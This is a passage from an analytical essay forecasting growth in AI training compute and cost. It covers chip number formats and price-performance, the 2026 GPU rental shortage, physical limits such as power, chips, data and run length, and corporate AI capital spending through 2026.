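Number formats can supply most of the remainder. A circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers takes up less of the chip than one for 32-bit numbers, so more of them fit, and each number takes half as long to fetch from memory. Chip designers also added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which is most of what a neural network needs. Epoch AI found that chips with tensor cores run 8 times as fast in the 16-bit format FP16 as in FP32 on average, and 13 times as fast in the 8-bit format INT8. For the H100, the gains are 15-fold and 30-fold. (On a later page, Epoch AI puts the H100's INT8 gain at 59-fold, probably because it counts a mode in which the chip skips zeros.)

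Higher utilization adds a smaller factor, about 1.5 by Cotra's estimate. Multiplied by an 8-fold to 15-fold gain from FP16, that gives a 12-fold to 22-fold gain, which is within the range in the table, though the match is loose. When Google's chips are excluded, costs grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, and the remainder over eight years shrinks to between nothing and about fivefold. The estimates of compute growth and cost growth also come from different sets of models, so the subtraction cannot show how much each improvement contributed.

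Most of these gains can happen only once. Cottier and colleagues call the improvements from number formats "one-time" in a footnote and leave them out of their depreciation rate. Developers can go from 32 bits to 16, then to 8 and 4, but after that there are almost no bits left to remove, and training usually needs more precision than running a finished model. Utilization cannot exceed 100 percent, so a developer that already achieves 50 percent has at most one doubling left. Tensor cores will keep improving along with the rest of the chip, but the gain from introducing them will not recur.

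If only the 1.4-fold trend remained, compute growth of four to five times a year would require costs to grow 2.9 to 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate of 3.5 times is within that range, which suggests that much of the one-time gain has already passed, although the estimate covers only language models. Over five years, costs would rise 525-fold at 3.5 times a year, compared with 80-fold at 2.4 times.

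### Price-performance improves in spurts

Prices also fall less evenly than the long-run trend suggests. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI calculated how much performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips. It multiplied each chip's speed by the bit length of its number format, so switching to a shorter format does not by itself count as progress. Over the whole period, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year, with an interval of 36 to 66 percent. But it rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from the H100 to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

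Over five years, growth of 6 percent a year in performance per dollar would multiply the computation a dollar buys by 1.3, growth of 49 percent would multiply it by 7, and a yearly doubling would multiply it by 32. A forecaster using only the latest year and a half of data could have arrived at either extreme. The average rate of 49 percent seems more durable. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which also works out to 49 percent a year.

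Chip prices change little between the release of one generation and the next. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 7 percent a year. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chip cost about $5,300 to manufacture. Some of the difference pays for research and development, but Nvidia could still raise or lower the price substantially without any change in technology. If competition pushed the price down to twice the manufacturing cost, a dollar would buy about 2.5 times as many H100s, though that would be another one-time gain.

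Price-performance also depends on the buyer. In the third quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and 18 times as much as the H20, the chip that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. The comparison favors Google because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for TPUs, but what buyers pay Nvidia for its chips. Google does face those lower costs when it trains its own models, however, so a price trend for the whole market may not fit the developer with the largest training run.

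Growth in the computing power bought each quarter came mostly from higher spending rather than better prices. Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's sample rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a factor of 16, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Buyers therefore got about 40 times as much computing power per quarter, and higher spending accounted for three-quarters of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

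### The shortage of 2026

So much extra spending can raise the price. Chipmakers need years to build new factories, and in the meantime buyers compete for a nearly fixed supply. If buyers spend 40 percent more on the same number of chips, the price rises 40 percent and they get no more computation. Forecasts like Cotra's, which multiply projected spending by a separate price trend, would show 40 percent more computation.

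Sources on GPU prices in 2026 track different kinds of price. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year rental contracts (*The Great GPU Shortage*). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* takes the median of the prices that cloud companies post each month for on-demand use. IntuitionLabs checked several companies' price lists in October 2026, and Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives resellers' prices for the chip itself.

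| Item | Earlier price | Later price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, per hour | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 at Amazon, prepaid block, per hour | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 (October 2026) | IntuitionLabs |
| H100 at Lambda, per hour | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 (October 2026) | IntuitionLabs |
| GPUs released since 2024, median per hour | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) | Sarı |
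| GPUs of 2020 to 2023, median per hour | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) | Sarı |
| Older GPUs, median per hour | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) | Sarı |
| H100 card, purchase | $26,000 (2025) | $25,000 to $35,000 (July 2026) | Epoch AI, Spheron |

Part of the rise for the newest GPUs comes from the group including better chips released after October 2024. The H100 figures are more reliable because the chip stayed the same. But the hourly price of an H100 in July 2026 ranged from $2.20 to $12.29 depending on the provider, so a comparison between two dates needs to use the same kind of contract for both.

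SemiAnalysis describes how reactions to the shortage made it worse. Demand for running AI models took up the spare capacity that most people in the industry had expected to lower H100 rents once Blackwell chips arrived. Memory chips became scarce too, and by early 2026 contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised prices by more than their own costs had risen. In response, some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters, which reduced supply, while others hurried to buy before prices rose further. SemiAnalysis helps AI developers find chips to rent and sells price data, so it knows this market well but has a stake in it.

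A forecaster who applied the 49 percent trend to H100 rents in October 2025 would have expected about $1.44 by March 2026. The actual contract price was 63 percent higher. This error matters to anyone renting chips that spring, but it has little effect on long-range forecasts. If training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, a price 63 percent above the forecast means they reach any given level less than five months sooner. A lasting change in the rate at which prices fall would affect long-range forecasts far more.

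Shortages also make the cost measures diverge. According to SemiAnalysis, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Under the amortization formula, hardware of that age has lost 48 to 62 percent of its value. A developer training on its own H100s would therefore record a falling cost per hour while forgoing as much rental income as when the chips were new.

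### Learning from production

Over longer periods, high demand can make computation cheaper. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The main alternative is a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of how much manufacturers produce. Cotra's price curve follows this second law until it nears its limit.

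*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law and a constant yearly percentage fall in cost on 62 technologies, fitting each to early data and predicting later costs. Wright's law did best, but the constant yearly fall was nearly as good because production of most of the technologies grew exponentially. If cumulative production multiplies by the same factor every year, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling of production is also a fixed percentage fall per year, so the two methods make the same prediction.

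A trend in time and a trend in cumulative production (Wright's law) give different forecasts when the growth of production changes, which is the case a forecaster of training costs most needs to get right. If cumulative production grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for quarterly chip sales, the 49 percent yearly gain in performance per dollar corresponds to b = 0.44, or a 26 percent lower price for each doubling of cumulative production. If that growth then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, performance per dollar would improve by only about 20 percent a year under Wright's law, while the trend in time would still give 49 percent. A slowdown in chip production, for instance because of limits on factories or power, would therefore also slow the fall in prices and make each further increase in compute more expensive than the trend in time implies.

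The value of b is very uncertain because it is based on three years of data in which Nvidia's pricing and the timing of one new chip generation had large effects. Chipmakers also learn from producing phone and computer chips. Causation can run the other way too, since buyers order more when chips become better value. Still, a forecast that treats chip prices as independent of production growth omits a link seen in many other industries.

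### The price of a given level of performance

Some much faster price declines are in the price of a given level of AI performance, not the price of compute. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, that price has fallen about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could achieve that score for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents a question.

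The price of reaching a given test score doesn't fall steadily either. It falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and score.

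Other definitions give far slower declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for AI models and used test scores to adjust them for quality. The adjusted price fell by about half each year (2.1-fold) over 2025 and 2026. Zhu's index covers prices across the market, whereas Roodman looked for the cheapest model at each score. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason at length produce enough extra tokens to cancel out the lower price per token. The quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changes the ranking of models, but it shifts the yearly price change by a factor of 1.6.

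The prices customers pay to use finished models cannot replace price-performance in a forecast of training costs, because most of their decline comes from something other than cheaper operations. On a logarithmic scale, hardware improving 49 percent a year accounts for less than a sixth of a 13-fold yearly fall. The rest can come from smaller models that perform as well as older large ones, more efficient software and lower profit margins. If a forecaster divided fivefold yearly growth in training compute by 13, the largest run would appear to get 62 percent cheaper every year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that it gets 3.5 times more expensive. Better methods make it cheaper to match an existing model, but a developer training a larger one still has to buy every additional operation at the current price of chips.

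## How chips, power, construction and training time limit growth

Training compute for the largest models has grown four to five times a year, although none of its components grew anything like that fast. Epoch AI measured the components separately for models since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time:

| Component | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 0.23 |
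| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 0.15 |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 0.18 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 times | 0.62 |

The components add up to 0.56 rather than 0.62 because the data for each component cover different models. Rising utilization may have added about 10 percent a year, but Epoch AI has utilization estimates for only 22 models.

The number of chips in a run depends on how many exist, how many of them one developer controls, and how many of those it gives to the run. The full split is therefore:

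training compute = world's computing power × developer's share × share given to the run × utilization × length of the run

The two shares and utilization are fractions, so they cannot exceed 1. Run length has no strict limit, but very long runs stop being worthwhile. Only the world's computing power, which is the number of chips times their speed, can keep growing for decades. Once the other factors level off, training compute can grow no faster than the world's computing power.

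Epoch AI estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year, while newly sold computing power is growing only 2.5-fold. How long training compute can keep growing faster depends on how much further the factors that have upper limits can increase.

### The largest AI supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The speed of these leading systems grew 2.5 times a year, with the number of chips and the speed per chip each growing 1.6 times. The largest system in March 2025 was Colossus, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) had built in Memphis. Extending the trends from there gives:

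| | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth per year | Leading system, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6 times | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9 times | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 2.0 times | 9 GW |

The power projection is sensitive to rounding. If power doubled every year from 300 MW, it would exceed 11 GW by June 2030, but with the 13-month doubling time that Pilz and colleagues also report, it would reach about 9 GW. Their 90 percent interval for power growth, 1.6 to 2.2 times a year, gives a range of 3.5 to 19 GW.

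Pilz and colleagues consider power the hardest of the three requirements to meet. They estimate that manufacturers will make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so the 2 million needed would be at most 27 percent of that year's output. The money also looked obtainable, even with another $90 billion for the building, since OpenAI had announced plans to spend up to $500 billion over four years on its Stargate data centers. But 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses. All the AI chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would together draw only slightly more, a little over 10 GW before overheads. Pilz and colleagues expect trouble with permits, equipment and local opposition, and think developers will respond by spreading training runs over several sites.

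So far the largest sites have stayed ahead of the trend from Colossus. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW in November 2026 for computing hardware alone. Adding Epoch AI's usual 20 percent for cooling and other overhead gives about 1.2 GW, compared with 0.9 GW on the trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

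The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.7 GW, including overhead, in the second quarter of 2028. Reaching 9 GW by June 2030 would then take growth by a factor of about 1.8 a year, slower than the recent pace. But nobody has started building anything close to 9 GW, so the prediction that power will be the obstacle remains untested.

Pilz and colleagues found that the fastest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. The speed required grew slightly faster than the speed available, at 3.4 times a year against 3.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, the tenfold lead would last 18 years at those rates.

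A rough calculation suggests that the lead still exists in late 2026. Epoch AI measures a data center in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak speed in 8-bit formats. The largest known data center, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and would perform about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 40 percent utilization. If the largest training run has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 in July 2025, it would now take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which Colossus 2 could complete in seven weeks.

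The record for computing power at a single site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, though simulating measurement errors gave rates from 2.3 to 5.1. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two much larger sites, each with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more, should bring the record back to the trend by early 2028. Someone who fits a line in mid-2027 could conclude that growth has stopped, much as compute growth seemed to stop after AlphaGo Zero.

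### How long a run should last

The training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A longer run gets more computation from the same chips, but starting earlier commits the developer to older hardware and methods.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by time T. It must choose a starting time S, when it buys its chips. If the computing speed a dollar buys grows at a rate g (again the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple), the compute accumulated by the deadline is

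compute = budget × H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the speed per dollar at time zero. Starting later raises the exponential term but leaves less time. Differentiating with respect to S gives a result proportional to g(T − S) − 1, which is zero when

T − S = 1 ÷ g

So the best length for a run is one divided by g, the rate of progress. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues put hardware progress at 0.281 a year, which on its own gives a best length of 3.6 years. Developers mostly fix the training method at the start of a run, so the rate at which algorithms improve also adds to g. In a later update, Epoch AI used hardware progress of 1.35 times a year and algorithmic progress of 3 times a year. Then g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

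For example, take two developers with equal budgets who want to finish on the same day. One starts 18 months before the deadline and the other 9 months before. Hardware and algorithms together improve 4.05 times a year, so the developer who waits gets 2.9 times as much effective compute per month from the same money. Its run lasts half as long, but it still finishes with 43 percent more. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

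| Length of the run | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67 percent |
| 6 months | 94 percent |
| 8.6 months | 100 percent |
| 12 months | 94 percent |
| 18 months | 70 percent |
| 24 months | 46 percent |

The limit on training time is flexible. A developer would lose only 6 percent by training for a year, but more than half by training for two. The best length is also uncertain, mainly because nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's range for that improvement is 2 to 6 times a year, which gives a best length of 12 months at the slowest rate and 6 months at the fastest.

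Growing budgets may shorten runs further. A developer that will have more money next year and cannot add chips to a run once it has begun has another reason to delay starting. With their 2022 inputs, Sevilla and colleagues found a best length of 6.5 months in this case. In May 2026 they added the case of a developer that can add newly bought chips mid-run, and got 10.2 months. Epoch AI thinks adding chips mid-run is feasible with some engineering effort, so it leaves budget growth out of its 8.6-month estimate.

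One objection is that developers rarely have a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many developers start runs at different times, so the largest model released in any quarter will come from the developer whose run was closest to the best length. This is convincing for frontier models, which are the relevant ones when forecasting the highest training cost. They also point out that uncertainty about progress favors short runs, and that a developer renting chips has an incentive to wait and then use many of them briefly.

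If current trends continue, training time will reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If it then stops growing and nothing else speeds up, compute growth falls from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, and growth over five years falls from 3,000-fold to 580-fold. Pilz and colleagues noted that their extrapolation has runs growing to 16 months by 2030. By the formula, a run that long would give the developer about a fifth less effective compute than it could have had.

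### Four limits to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest training run would then use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow. The last column of this table shows when runs would reach those sizes if they grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

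| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | When growth reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 2027 to 2029 |
| Power at several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2027 to 2030 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2028 to 2031 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 2028 to 2033 |
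| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 2030 to 2033 |

Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10^29 FLOP was feasible, and that power would probably limit growth first, followed by chips. The ranges are very wide, but at this growth rate compute would cover even the 3,000-fold range in the data row in only five years.

The power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 MW including all supporting equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP uses 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, 8-bit formats to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW (27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24). The run would last about seven months instead of Llama's 72 days, which is within the economic limit. If it lasted only 72 days, it would need 17 GW.

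Epoch AI projected that US data center capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, and that other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. It guessed that the largest company would have a third of this and could devote 80 percent of its share, or 8 GW, to one training run. Because the 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, it depends heavily on the growth rate. If total capacity grows 20 percent a year instead of 15, AI gets almost 60 GW.

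Epoch AI's central estimate of about 10 GW for the largest company in 2030 already looks too low. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is OpenAI's internal forecast, but even if it takes a year or two longer, the company would still reach 10 GW before 2030.

If a developer's power is spread over several sites, each site can process part of a batch of training data, and the sites then combine their results to update the model. Epoch AI calculated that combining the results around an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber would take 110 milliseconds plus the time to transmit the data. A 300-day run could still make 240 million updates, enough to train a model with far more than 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI also expected that developers could afford enough fiber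 to carry the data.

Sources disagree about how far developers have tested training across multiple sites. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 across several supercomputers. But in 2026, Epoch AI wrote that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and had been demonstrated only below frontier scale. The reports may refer to nearby sites, which are easier to connect than sites in different regions.

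Epoch AI expected chip production to grow 30 to 100 percent a year, limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that these two were still the bottlenecks in 2025. Even so, supply appears to be growing fast enough for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. A developer with a fifth of the world's chips could do such a run once the world had about 100 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and if that total grows 2.5 times a year, it will pass 100 million in the autumn of 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which expected slower growth from an earlier start, also projects a world stock of 100 million by the end of 2027.

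The amount of existing text sets the data limit. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds around 500 trillion, about 30 times as many. Developers get the most from their compute by increasing model size and data in proportion, so 30 times the data calls for 30 times the parameters and about 900 times the compute. This gives a limit of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP for web text alone. Images and video might add as much again or more. Models can also generate training data, which Epoch AI estimated would roughly double the compute needed for a given result.

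Latency is the time a step of the calculation takes to finish. A network's layers must run in sequence, and Epoch AI estimated that each takes at least 110 microseconds per batch, however many chips share the work. Larger models have more layers and train on more batches, so at some size a run can no longer finish within nine months. Larger batches would help, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns per step.

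Nobody has yet come close to the limits set by data or latency. Grok 4 used less than a hundredth of the compute at the low end of the range for data, and about one six-thousandth of the low end for latency. Data could still become a problem by 2028 if the pessimistic estimate is right. The later training stage that teaches models to reason reduces their dependence on new human text, because they can practice on problems with checkable answers.

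### Construction lead times

Supply also takes time to arrive, and the wait gets longer as projects get bigger. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing equipment adds about a year between the decision to build and the use of the result:

| Main task | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
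| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in training compute all at once. They would rather pay for a smaller increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. If each round takes longer than the one before, growth slows even when every round succeeds.

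Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment, a total that was growing 2.2 times a year. At a constant growth rate, it would reach $1 trillion in about 2030, but longer lead times delay that until about 2035. Treating the growth as a series of 2.2-fold steps roughly reproduces the later date. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 steps, each of 0.34 orders of magnitude. If the first step takes a year, and each order of magnitude of growth adds a year to the length of a step, the second takes 1.34 years, the third 1.68, and so on. Together the steps take 9.3 years instead of 5.3, so equipment worth $15 billion in mid-2025 would reach $1 trillion in late 2034.

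This answer also depends on a rate that nobody knows well. Epoch AI considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, in which case the same steps take 6.7 years and end in early 2032. Epoch AI also says that better predictions of a model's economic value could let investors decide on the next round before the last one has paid off.

Construction has so far gone faster than Epoch AI assumed. In 2025 it expected Meta's Hyperion site to be complete in late 2029 or 2030, but it now projects 2028. It estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes 2.1 years to build, counting from the first visible land clearing or construction. That figure leaves out earlier work on financing, permits and power contracts, which the lead-time argument includes. The longest delays in the table are for chip factories, and data-center construction times cannot test those.

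### A rising share of the world's chips

A developer can add computing power faster than the world does if it takes chips that would otherwise have gone to someone else:

growth of a developer's compute = growth of its share × growth of the world's compute

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled. OpenAI's share of that stock therefore rose by a third. The stock consists of all chips sold so far, minus those that have worn out, so its growth rate will approach that of new sales. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, a developer whose computing power grows fourfold a year will eventually have to multiply its share by 1.6 every year.

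A developer's share of the world's AI chips cannot keep growing 1.6 times a year for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of working AI chips worldwide at the end of 2025. If its share started at 12.5 percent and grew at that rate, OpenAI would be using about a third of the chips in two years and all of them in four and a half. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent, so if both grew fourfold a year, they would be using every chip in about four years. The share grows more slowly in Epoch AI's own example, which assumes that the world's stock keeps tripling every year. Two developers that start with a combined 20 percent then double their share in 2.5 years and have about 80 percent within five.

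The leading AI developers could still take over many chips from other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of working AI chips, and adding the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably left the total under half. The rest served cloud customers, other developers' models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media users. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, which increased Anthropic's share without requiring any new chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both rates exceed the growth of chip output, although part of the extra money went to higher rents rather than more computing.

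A developer can also give more of its chips to a single run. On the fivefold trend, the largest run at the end of 2025 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could have performed that in nine days at 40 percent utilization, which is about 2 percent of the computing they could do in a year. In theory, a developer has far more room to grow this way than by increasing its share of the world's chips.

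Developers need most of their non-training chips for experiments and for running the models their customers pay for. In 2025, Epoch AI thought that moving chips into training could sustain fivefold growth in training compute for only one or two years after a developer's total compute began to grow more slowly. Customer demand for AI output also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which makes moving chips into training more expensive.

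Once both shares stop rising, either chip production must grow faster or training compute must grow more slowly. Performance per dollar is improving 49 percent a year, so spending on chips would have to grow 2.7 times a year for new computing power to grow fourfold each year. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to be around $1 trillion in 2027, and with 2.7-fold yearly growth it would exceed $7 trillion in 2029. If chip output instead kept growing 2.5 times a year and training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would double about every nine months, compared with every five months now.

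## How spending on training responds to returns

Whether companies would spend $7 trillion a year on chips and data centers depends on how much money their earlier investments make. Carey and Cotra both fixed their spending limits in advance, but no company has a fixed sum that it is willing to spend on training, so a spending limit for 2030 is a forecast, mostly of what AI will have earned by 2029. Carey allowed only for lower returns, noting that the compute trend might end early if AI research proved less economically useful than people expected.

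### A limit tied to revenue

Suppose a developer is willing to spend up to a certain share of its revenue on its largest training run. The limit then grows as fast as revenue does, and the time-to-limit formula still applies. The table below assumes that the run now takes 5 percent of revenue, that the developer would go as high as 50 percent, and that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year:

| Revenue | Time until the cost reaches the limit |
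|---|---|
| Falls 20 percent a year | 1.6 years |
| Grows 20 percent a year | 2.2 years |
| Doubles every year | 4.1 years |
| Triples every year | 15 years |
| Grows 3.5-fold a year | Never |

Revenue has recently grown at rates near the bottom of this table or beyond it. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew tenfold in 2025, then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Deutsche Bank expects the AI industry outside China to take in more than $200 billion in 2026, up from less than $1 billion in 2022, according to *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026) on the Chinese news site 新浪网. That is at least 3.7-fold growth a year, slightly faster than training costs have grown, but it is much harder to sustain from $200 billion than from $1 billion.

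Companies also revise their plans several times a year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the capital expenditure that four of the largest investors expect for 2026, shown here in billions of dollars:

| Date of forecast | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | over 140 (estimate) |
| July 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 |
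| October 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 |

The total rose by at least 12 percent in six months. Only Microsoft made a cut, and because this was due to outside suppliers delivering capacity late, it is not evidence of a change in demand.

Investors can also press companies to spend less. In October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported its slowest advertising growth in five quarters but kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion. Its shares then lost almost $500 billion in value, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Meta's shares fell about 10 percent after its results. Advertising pays for much of this investment, so weaker advertising could slow AI spending even if AI itself sells well. A falling share price also makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares, which these companies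 increasingly do. None of these companies had responded by cutting its 2026 spending plans.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Forecasters who want a firmer limit on training spending usually look to large government projects. Carey set his limit on government spending at 1 percent of GDP, as if the Manhattan Project had cost that much each year, but the project cost nearly 1 percent in total over three years. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put spending in its peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $122 billion in today's economy.

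If Carey had used 0.4 percent, his limit would have been $80 billion, which is 2.5 times (0.40 orders of magnitude) lower. At the corrected growth rates for his costs, this would bring the date forward by only five to six months. It would bring the date forward by nine months if costs grew 3.5-fold a year, and by two years at Epoch AI's slower rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year.

The 1 percent figure may also be appropriate. A government could spend three years buying the hardware for one enormous run, and the total bill could then be compared with the total cost of the Manhattan Project. The 0.4 percent figure is the right comparison for a yearly budget.

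Berg and Ho used the Apollo program as their upper case. They estimated that NASA's spending peaked at 0.8 percent of GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year today. Carey's figure is 0.5 percent. They calculated that if the government spent $244 billion a year on AI for three years, put 80 percent of it into hardware, and then trained one model for 100 days, the training run would use 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. They also found that Nvidia's sales to American companies were already on course to supply about $230 billion of hardware a year, so the private sector was heading for Apollo's share of the economy without a national project.

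The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program are weak evidence about the maximum that companies might spend on AI training. Neither project had to earn its money back, and a company that expects a profit may spend much more than a government would on such projects. Private investment booms are a closer match. In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, Tunguz puts US railroad spending at 6.0 percent of GDP in 1870 and telecommunications spending at 1.2 percent in 2000.

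Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), points out, though, that railroads were built to last a century, whereas AI data centers are short-lived and need frequent new hardware. If chips lose 28 percent of their value a year, as Cottier and colleagues assume, half their value is gone in just over two years. Investors who put 6 percent of GDP into chips would need to earn it back far sooner than the railroad companies did.

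### Capital expenditure since 2024

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle spent $241 billion on capital expenditure in 2024, or 0.82 percent of US GDP, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies increased this spending by 70 percent in 2025, which would bring the total to about $410 billion. For 2026, Deutsche Bank expects the same five companies to spend almost $800 billion, roughly 2.5 percent of GDP.

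Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026 is almost ten times the research budget on which Carey based his private limit, and Google's is about twelve times. The comparison is loose because capital expenditure also pays for warehouses and for the servers behind web searches. But it shows that a company's current budget is a poor guide to what it will spend once it expects a large return. In 2018, neither company was spending close to $200 billion a year on anything resembling AI research.

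Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that capital expenditure was consuming most of the operating profits of the companies leading the AI buildout. By October, Deutsche Bank was reporting that spending exceeded the cash these businesses generated and that the cloud companies were borrowing to cover the difference.

By late October 2026 the five companies had also disclosed over $3 trillion in future commitments for leases, construction, energy and equipment, as 金融界 reported in *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet accounted for more than $1 trillion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion.

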